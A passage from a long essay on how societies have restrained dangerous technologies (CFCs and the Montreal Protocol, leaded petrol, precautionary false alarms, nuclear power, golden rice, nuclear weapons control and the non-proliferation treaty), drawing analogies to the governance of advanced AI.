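The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

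At this point nobody had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs, and manufacturers disputed the hypothesis. The United States nevertheless banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Other uses, such as refrigeration and foam, kept growing.

In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Researchers had rightly warned of ozone loss, but their models had predicted a loss of only a few per cent over many decades. The models left out reactions on the icy clouds of the polar stratosphere, which turn chlorine into a more destructive form.

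In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica that season soon provided strong evidence that they did.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

A small number of companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so governments had few firms to watch. Millions of motorists burned leaded petrol, but regulators could have acted at the refinery in that case too. DuPont largely stopped working on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986 as they became likely. The substitutes cost more, so they could sell widely only if governments restricted CFCs.

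The protocol also penalised countries that stayed out by requiring members to stop importing CFCs from them, and later products that contained CFCs. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for the change. Eventually every country in the United Nations joined.

The first target was too weak. The most widely used CFC lasts about a century in the air, so only about 1 per cent of it breaks down each year. Even at half the old rate, emissions would have exceeded this loss and the concentration would have kept rising. But the signatories had agreed that a two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on these chemicals for all members. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

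Anyone with the right instruments could check the results of the Montreal Protocol. In 2018, data from monitoring stations showed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. According to the 2022 international scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to the agreed limits. Many of the substitutes adopted under the protocol are powerful greenhouse gases, and its members agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.

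### What separated the two cases

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. Kehoe had made almost the same promise about lead fifty years earlier. DuPont kept its promise. In March 1988, days after an international panel reported a worldwide loss of ozone, it announced that it would stop production. The main difference from lead was that people outside the industry could produce the evidence. The US Atomic Energy Commission had paid for Molina and Rowland's work, and the British government for the Antarctic measurements. When companies control most of the evidence about their own product, as AI developers do now, a promise to stop if someone proves harm protects the public much less.

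The burden of proof also differed. Opponents of lead had to prove that it was harming the public, which nobody could do without the long studies that the government never funded. With CFCs, governments were willing to act on a plausible mechanism and a hole in the ozone layer that scientists had not fully explained. They also had environmental agencies and laws that did not exist in the 1920s, so the difference was partly due to the period rather than the product.

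Whether manufacturers could profit from switching mattered more than whether an alternative already existed. Alcohol blends were available as an alternative to leaded petrol in 1925, while good substitutes for many uses of CFCs were still in development in 1987. Needleman and Gee recount a dinner in the 1970s at which Needleman asked a DuPont representative why the company had not developed a safer petrol additive. He replied that DuPont's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so it would not spend $100 million on research. With CFCs, DuPont could expect to sell the replacements.

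The ozone layer can repair itself because sunlight constantly makes new ozone, but this will take most of a century and will not undo the extra cancers. Lead left the air much faster, and the average level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. But the brain damage to children who had already breathed it is permanent. McFarland and colleagues project that in 2030, when Americans born in 1970 turn sixty, the US population will still be missing 709 million IQ points.

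## False alarms and the cost of holding technology back

Leaded petrol and CFCs are famous because they did great harm, and cases chosen for that reason cannot show how often governments restrict something harmless. A 2001 European collection of neglected warnings had this gap. Its editors noticed and asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

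### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts, collecting 88 alleged false alarms. Two of them updated the work in 2013 for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. They accept a case as a false alarm only if authorities took measures against a suspected risk and later evidence shows with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. They sorted the 88 cases as follows.

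| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Authorities never regulated it | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics of the restriction had overlooked other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

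The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer, through a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. American regulators also held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria. Other false alarms did not lead to restrictions on a technology. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize against a blight that turned out to be mild, and in 1976 the government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

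The study concludes that false alarms are rare, but its list cannot show how rare. The 88 cases are complaints, mostly from a handful of critical books, so they leave out products that were never developed. Of these cases, 64 are classed as real, undecided or false risks. The share of false alarms among the 64 ranges from 6 per cent, if all the undecided risks are real, to 56 per cent, if none of them is. Many may stay undecided because harmlessness is hard to prove. The chapter notes that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans.

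Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and Tickner counted many uncertain risks as real. He says, for example, that they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and took disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. Cox argues that even a non-existent risk could pass as real by these criteria. Their list gives him some support, since its real risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring the US Food and Drug Administration considers generally safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they stand by their main finding.

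Their definition also leaves out rules that cost too much for the good they do. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argues that American safety rules often have an "inordinately high cost per life saved" (evidence reviewed in Viscusi, 2024). Such a rule can address a real risk and still waste money that would have saved more people if spent elsewhere.

### When inaction is dangerous too

Many of the scientists who advised President Ford on swine flu recommended vaccinating everyone because they thought it "better to be safe than sorry". But caution could equally have been a reason not to inject 200 million people in response to an outbreak that had killed one soldier. The vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 recipients.

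The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this difficulty into a general objection to strict versions of the precautionary principle, most fully in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. A rule against any step that might cause serious harm forbids building a nuclear power station, but it also forbids banning one, because people would then burn more coal. Since the rule forbids every option, including doing nothing, no one can use it to decide what to do. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice new and vivid dangers and overlook familiar ones.

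The mild version in the Rio Declaration says only that uncertainty is no excuse for delay, so it avoids this objection but gives little guidance. A better reply is to keep the strict rule for a few extreme cases. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that people should guard against the worst outcome, whatever its probability, if they have no reliable probabilities, have little to gain by taking the risk, and could suffer an unacceptable loss. Sunstein himself supports a similar rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

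People still have to agree on which harms could be catastrophic and irreversible. In 2014 the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his colleagues reserved strict precaution for threats of worldwide ruin. They concluded that this excluded nuclear power, because accidents do mostly local damage, but included genetically modified crops, which might spread everywhere. Many plant scientists would disagree about the crops. Gardiner's condition about small gains is just as open to dispute for superintelligence, since Bostrom thinks the gains would be immense.

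### Weighing the two errors

A simple calculation avoids Sunstein's problem by counting the dangers on both sides. Suppose a technology has a probability p of being harmful. If it is harmful, releasing it does harm H. If it is harmless, banning it forgoes a benefit B. A ban pays when

p·H > (1 − p)·B

which is the same as p > B/(B + H).

Suppose a technology would save 100,000 lives if harmless and kill 900,000 people if harmful. A ban would save more lives on average if the chance of harm is above 10 per cent. But if officials could spot the harm and withdraw the technology after a tenth of those deaths, it would kill only 90,000 people, and the threshold would rise to about 53 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance of harm, officials should therefore ban the technology if its effects are irreversible, but allow it if they can stop them in time.

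Officials can also wait and learn more. Suppose a study would show for certain whether the technology is harmful, but people would miss a tenth of the benefit, or 10,000 lives saved, while it ran. The table gives the expected number of lives saved, compared with a permanent ban.

| Chance of harm | Deaths if harmful | Release now | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900,000 | −100,000 | 72,000 |
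| 5% | 900,000 | 50,000 | 85,500 |
| 20% | 90,000 (withdrawn in time) | 62,000 | 72,000 |
| 5% | 90,000 (withdrawn in time) | 90,500 | 85,500 |

If nobody can stop the harm, the study is worth doing unless the chance of harm is below about 1 per cent. If officials can withdraw the product, they should release it at once when the chance is below 10 per cent, because any harm will show up in ordinary use, and the damage will be tolerable.

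A poor study changes these results. If it detected only half of all harmful technologies, a technology with a 20 per cent chance of harm beforehand would still have an 11 per cent chance after passing, and the ban should stay. The seven-month investigation that let leaded petrol back on sale was this kind of study. If a ban also stops the research, people die during the delay and nobody learns anything from it. When the possible harm is human extinction, even a small p justifies a ban, unless B is also enormous, as it may be if people would otherwise go on dying of old age.

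### Nuclear power

The fear of nuclear accidents had a real basis. According to WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), up to 4,000 people could eventually die from the radiation released in 1986. That figure covers the most heavily exposed groups, and some estimates for all of Europe are in the tens of thousands.

Coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear power does. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. Their estimate assumes that coal would have replaced 95 per cent of the nuclear power and gas the rest, as World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear* explains. If they are right, it would take 45 accidents that each killed 40,000 people to cancel the benefit.

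It is hard to count the lives that unbuilt nuclear plants would have saved. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) project the growth in nuclear power before Chernobyl forward and conclude that the accident left the world with 389 fewer plants. They use satellite data to estimate how much the air in the nearest city improves when a plant opens. They put the worldwide loss at 318 million years of life, but warn readers not to take the figure literally, and they could not estimate how many meltdowns the slowdown prevented.

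The figure is probably much too high. The missing plants are nearly as numerous as the 441 reactors now operating. If they had prevented about as many deaths as Kharecha and Hansen credit to existing reactors, each death would have to account for more than 170 lost years of life for the figure to be right. At a more plausible 10 to 20 years per death, the loss would still be roughly 20 to 40 million years of life.

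Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimate that holding back nuclear power has led to 2.3 million premature deaths in the United States alone since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. But they assume that without the accident the country would have had 200 more reactors and that reactors would have become about three times as powerful.

Critics of such estimates doubt that caution caused most of the slowdown. The European Environment Agency chapter notes that by late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned plants and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also argues that the disaster was only one cause of the decline.

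However, cost and caution are hard to separate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, commissioned case studies of technologies that people held back from despite large benefits. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises them and reports that safety oversight made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. The cause was clearly political in Italy, where voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum. The country then closed its plants and banned new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

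Caution may even have made accidents more likely. Makarin and colleagues find that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement because they were not building new ones, and older reactors have more accidents. Builders also lost practice. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut construction costs by a steady fraction, but afterwards costs rose. A government can lift a ban quickly, but recovering decades of missing experience takes much longer. Isachenkov (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*, describes a return to nuclear power four decades after the disaster.

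### Golden rice

Golden rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections such as measles. Scientists had developed the first version by 2000, but Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it. The Philippines approved it for farming in 2021, and in April 2024 a court there revoked the approval after a filing by Greenpeace, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Greenpeace's Cruel War on Genetically Engineered Crops Grinds On*.

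Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) reports the highest recent estimate of the harm, by the researcher Abi Olvera. She calculates that the delay killed about 106,000 children and blinded another 210,000 to 425,000. Over twenty years, that is about 5,300 deaths a year. By one estimate, vitamin A deficiency killed only about 17,000 people worldwide in 2021, so her figure can be right only if the rice would have been very widely used or death rates were much higher in earlier years. Death rates were higher, but probably not by enough to make up for slow adoption.

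In *Golden Rice*, the economists Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) defend their earlier estimate that delaying the rice led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. They had assumed that farmers could have started growing it in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Stone disputes this. In WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, he says that the rice had not done well in test plots in the Philippines and that its developers had not applied for approval there. Activists destroyed one plot in 2013, but he thinks this made little difference.

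Wesseler and Zilberman reply that regulation itself slowed the breeding. Regulators require a separate, expensive approval for each insertion of new genes. Breeders therefore picked one insertion and crossed it into local varieties over many generations, instead of trying many at once. If that insertion performs badly, they lose years. This is a good answer to Stone, because it explains how the rules could have contributed to a rice's failure in the field. It does not show that a better rice would have been ready by 2002, so the loss is probably real but smaller than either estimate.

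The risk that justified this caution was small. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that foods from genetically modified crops were less safe to eat than others. The 88-case study nonetheless lists these crops as undecided. The Scientific Alliance, a British lobby group, called that listing a "knee-jerk reaction" in an article on Cambridge Network.

### Human challenge trials

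In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for people to catch the disease. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers did not run a challenge trial for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines through the usual process.

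Nobody knows precisely how much was lost. Critics argued in 2020 that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who fell seriously ill, and that results from healthy young adults might not hold for older people. Scientists also needed time to prepare a suitable strain of the virus, and factories could make few doses at first, so earlier approval would not have brought every vaccination forward by the same amount. But the volunteers would have agreed to the risk and borne most of it themselves, which makes refusing the volunteers harder to defend than refusing a product that puts everyone at risk.

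### Why people held back

Korzekwa's main explanation is social disapproval backed by regulation. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would have risked its whole future as well as a fine. Regulators also have reason to refuse, because the public blames them if they approve something that kills people but rarely if they block something that would have saved lives. Makarin and colleagues add a self-interested motive. They estimate that American fossil fuel companies increased their political donations by about 40 per cent in the election cycle after Chernobyl, though the estimate is imprecise.

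Scientists have the most influence over a technology while it is young. One proposal for limiting global warming is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Korzekwa estimates the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. For years climate scientists treated research on it as taboo. After the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Opponents still object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but they have also stopped the small experiments that could help show whether it is.

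Korzekwa sees a major reason to doubt that these cases show people resisting temptation. Cleaner air and an earlier end to a pandemic benefit everyone a little, but the companies that could have supplied them might not have earned much more. AI developers expect to keep a large share of the gains, so they have a stronger reason to press ahead. Restraint would also have to be more complete with AI, because a single system might be enough to endanger everyone, whereas halving the number of nuclear reactors would remove roughly half the danger from nuclear power.

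## Nuclear weapons and the failure of early international control

Nuclear weapons resemble superintelligence more closely than nuclear power does, since one arsenal can endanger everyone and governments expected great advantages from having one. The danger was foreseeable by 1933, when the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard saw how a nuclear explosive might work, five years before anyone discovered that uranium nuclei can split. Scientists and governments therefore had several chances to control the technology before it spread.

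### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

Szilard's idea was a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases more than one new neutron, and these split further nuclei. If the number of neutrons doubles at each step, about 80 steps are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. Szilard, who had fled the Nazis to England, patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and disliked secrecy on principle.

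Szilard was in New York in January 1939 when news arrived of fission, the splitting of uranium. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

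By mid-March their experiments had shown that a splitting nucleus releases about two neutrons, and German troops had occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, outvoted Fermi, who then asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold back the papers. Szilard's circle then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers.

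The French group under Frédéric Joliot refused to withhold its results. It had already published the discovery that fission releases neutrons, and in April it published how many. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Joliot and his colleagues believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away and feared that a rival would publish first. They had also heard of the scheme only from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, so they doubted that everyone would comply. A letter from Fermi might have persuaded them, but it would probably not have kept the secret for long. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that Fermi, Joliot and J. Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a fission chain reaction within about a week of one another. The physicists also expected a war, whereas the biologists who paused some genetic experiments in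 1974 did so in peacetime.

Self-censorship became fairly complete only in 1940, and it may then have done some good. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly, a mistake Fermi's figures could have corrected, and relied instead on heavy water from a single source that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists did publish work on graphite and heavy water, and Ord notes that the countries that needed it seem to have overlooked it.

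The silence also revealed that secret work was under way. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and urged Stalin to build one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("The Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born in 1913"). Ord dates the Soviet discovery to 1940.

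The missing papers probably mattered less than the story suggests. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) had already called for military work on atomic energy, relying mostly on papers published abroad. In September 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a summary of Britain's bomb research. The Soviet Union learned far more from what the physicists had published before 1940, and from what spies stole afterwards, than from the gap in the journals.

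The *Physical Review* published many of the withheld papers after the war, in April 1946, including those on the discovery of plutonium (APS News, 2024). Katja Grace, who studied the case for MIRI, found that Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

### Whether a test could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Teller realised that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. The explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the heat from that fusion might spread the reaction around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American project, later recalled thinking it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

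Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion. Fusing nuclei heat the air while its electrons radiate energy away, so the reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. The physicists found that the losses were always larger, even when they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. The project went ahead, and the first test took place in New Mexico in July 1945.

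Teller and two colleagues wrote a full report on the question in August 1946, a year after that test. They found that the losses exceeded the gains by a factor of only about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperatures, though no bomb being considered at the time could heat enough air that far. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they added that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made further work "highly desirable". The physicists had presumably relied on similar reasoning when they went ahead with the test, and some of them still wanted to improve it a year later.

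They were right. In 1979, physicists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, showed that no explosion could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. But being right does not mean that their check was good enough. According to a 1959 magazine article cited by Nautilus, Compton would proceed only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The larger risk was a mistake in the calculation. In 1954, American scientists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release as much energy as 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If one such calculation in a hundred contains a serious error, nobody can rely on a result of three in a million.

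Wartime secrecy ruled out an outside review. Ord suggests that, even under secrecy, a second team could have worked on the problem independently and a "red team" could have made the strongest possible case against testing. Neither check would have given the rest of humanity a say. An American halt would not have removed the danger either, because Germany had its own programme. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a chain reaction would stay under control.

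### The plans of 1944 to 1946

In 1944, before the atomic bomb was ready, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project and begin talks with him on joint control. Accounts differ on whether Bohr persuaded Roosevelt. Ord writes that he did, but that Churchill blocked the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Bohr only thought he had made an impression, and that Roosevelt came away suspecting he was a security risk. In hindsight, telling Stalin would have revealed little, since Soviet spies were already supplying the secrets, but it might not have won his trust.

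After Hiroshima, ideas about international control that would normally have seemed naive became official policy. In March 1946 a group of consultants that included Oppenheimer wrote a plan for the American government, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report after the two officials in charge. The report argued that inspection alone would fail, because much of the same equipment can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and an inspector at a national plant would have to guess what its owners intended. It therefore proposed a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, which alone would be allowed to run dangerous plants. Any nation that ran such a plant would then be in violation, whatever the plant's purpose.

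The authority would also own the uranium mines. It would do its own weapons research so that it could recognise new dangers, and distribute its plants among countries so that none could seize most of them if the agreement collapsed. The consultants wrongly assumed that they could "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it.

President Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work and made important changes to the plan. He introduced his version on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

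| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authority would own | All uranium mines, refineries and plants for bomb material | Only activities "potentially dangerous to world security"; private firms could mine and refine | Nothing |
| How it would verify compliance | By running dangerous plants itself and inspecting the rest | In much the same way, starting with a survey of Soviet resources | Through a UN committee, subject to the great powers' veto |
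| Who gives up what, and when | Both sides reveal and hand over facilities in stages; American bombs go last | The Soviet Union reveals its resources first; American bombs go last | All countries destroy their bombs within three months |
| What happens to violators | The plan relies on openness and cooperation | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country applies its own laws |

In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice amounted to a veto.

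### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of the stages was a serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union could bargain with only two things the Americans did not know: how far its research had got and how much uranium it had. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal both, after which the United States could still abandon the agreement and keep its bombs. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

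Inspection was also a greater threat to Stalin than to Truman. A survey of Soviet mines and laboratories would have doubled as a list of targets, and several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Foreigners travelling freely could have weakened the regime. The United States and its allies also dominated the United Nations, so a Soviet adviser expected any international authority to be American in practice.

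One explanation is that the Americans ruined a workable idea by choosing Baruch and insisting on terms that favoured them. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another explanation is that no terms would have satisfied Stalin. He fully committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

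A third explanation applies to arms control in general. Inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal enough to make the other side easier to attack. In 1946 the United States could not detect a secret programme without extensive access to Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union regarded such access as a threat to its survival.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Success might have required Stalin's death in 1945, for example, or two sides of equal strength. The evidence about Stalin's intentions supports this conclusion although, as they acknowledge, historians have studied the Soviet side much less. Later agreements also support the third explanation. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the first limits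 on missiles in 1972, relied largely on monitoring from outside by instruments and satellites. Without that technology, even a less ambitious treaty in 1946 would have faced much the same problem.

### The arms race and two near-accidents

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American planners. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The world total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and had fallen to roughly 12,000 by 2026.

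Arsenals of this size created a risk of accidents. In January 1961 an American B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each more than 200 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. As it fell, one of them went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. A government weapons engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

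In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system detected what appeared to be five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered it. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation, but they would have had only minutes to decide.

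Each country could make its switches and warning systems safer without the other's consent, and both did. Still, the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk was small. With a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year, the world would still have about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years.

### Why the Non-Proliferation Treaty did better

Governments gave up on a single authority. The UN's atomic commission dissolved in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, as *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments began signing in 1968, the five countries that had already tested bombs could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any and agreed to let IAEA inspectors keep account of their nuclear material,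 which became the agency's main task. In return, they received help with nuclear power.

Baruch's plan had required each superpower to trust the other with its security. The new treaty left both arsenals alone and mainly restricted third countries. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear countries also had reasons to join. Many relied on an ally's bombs for protection, and a country that gave up the bomb wanted its neighbours to do the same.

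In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 only nine countries had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, since many countries never wanted a bomb, but South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined. The treaty has also had serious failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member, had run a large secret nuclear programme alongside its declared sites.

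The five nuclear powers have been slower to keep their side of the bargain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement in force. Each country can now add warheads without breaking a treaty limit, and neither has a right to inspect the other's.

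### If anyone could make a bomb

All these arrangements depended on the scarcity of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that a uranium bomb needs, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. By Ord's figures, each American uranium bomb took about ten tonnes of natural uranium, which contains roughly 70 kilograms of uranium-235. Separating the uranium-235 accounted for about 60 per cent of the cost of the wartime project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Making plutonium, the other bomb material, requires a nuclear reactor.

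Uranium ore is too common for anyone to control all of it for long, although the United States and Britain tried, and held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade supply by the end of the war. Inspectors can instead concentrate on the few plants that turn ore into bomb material. But making that material has become easier. After the war, small teams developed centrifuges that separate uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the wartime methods and are easier to hide than a huge factory. The nearest equivalent bottleneck in AI is the advanced chip, but a finished model is much easier to copy than plutonium is to make.

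In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. He imagines that Szilard discovers a way to release nuclear energy by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Anyone could then destroy a city with materials from a hardware shop. Szilard might keep the discovery secret, but someone else would eventually find the same method, and no government could confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries.

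Very few people would have to misuse the method. If one person in a million wanted to, there would be about 8,000 such people today. Police who stopped 99 per cent of them would still miss 80, and to bring the expected number below one they would have to stop 99.99 per cent. A treaty between governments would be useless without this policing, because the danger would come from individuals.

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. He hypothesises that if people keep inventing, they will eventually find a technology that almost certainly devastates civilisation, unless the world is governed very differently by then. Preventing this would require policing that can stop nearly anyone before they act, and global institutions that can make every country cooperate. As an extreme illustration, he describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around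 the neck. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, AI looks for signs of forbidden activity, and officers step in when it finds any.

Such a system would itself be a grave danger. A government able to stop every bomb-maker could also use that power to stop every protest. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that a world government would make lasting tyranny more likely, because people would have no freer country to compare it with or escape to. Bostrom acknowledges this danger and says that his hypothesis, even if true, gives only one reason to create such powers, which people must weigh against the reasons not to.

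His conclusion is hard to avoid in the world of his thought experiment. But nobody knows whether such an invention exists in the actual world, so people would be giving up a lot of freedom with certainty to prevent a disaster that may never come. If they waited for proof, however, they might have only days to set up a system that takes years to build. Less drastic measures can reduce the risk in the meantime. For example, governments can restrict dangerous materials, as they have with plutonium, without recording everyone's conversations.

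## Scientists and companies governing themselves

Governments often restrict a dangerous technology only after someone has built it. Its developers can act sooner because they understand it first and can stop working on it. In 1939, Szilard failed to persuade nuclear physicists to withhold their papers. In 1974, a group of biologists succeeded with a larger request, a halt to some experiments. AI developers now promise restraint too, and the biologists' success helps show when people keep such promises.

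### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg dismissed the objection at first, but he postponed the experiment after consulting colleagues.

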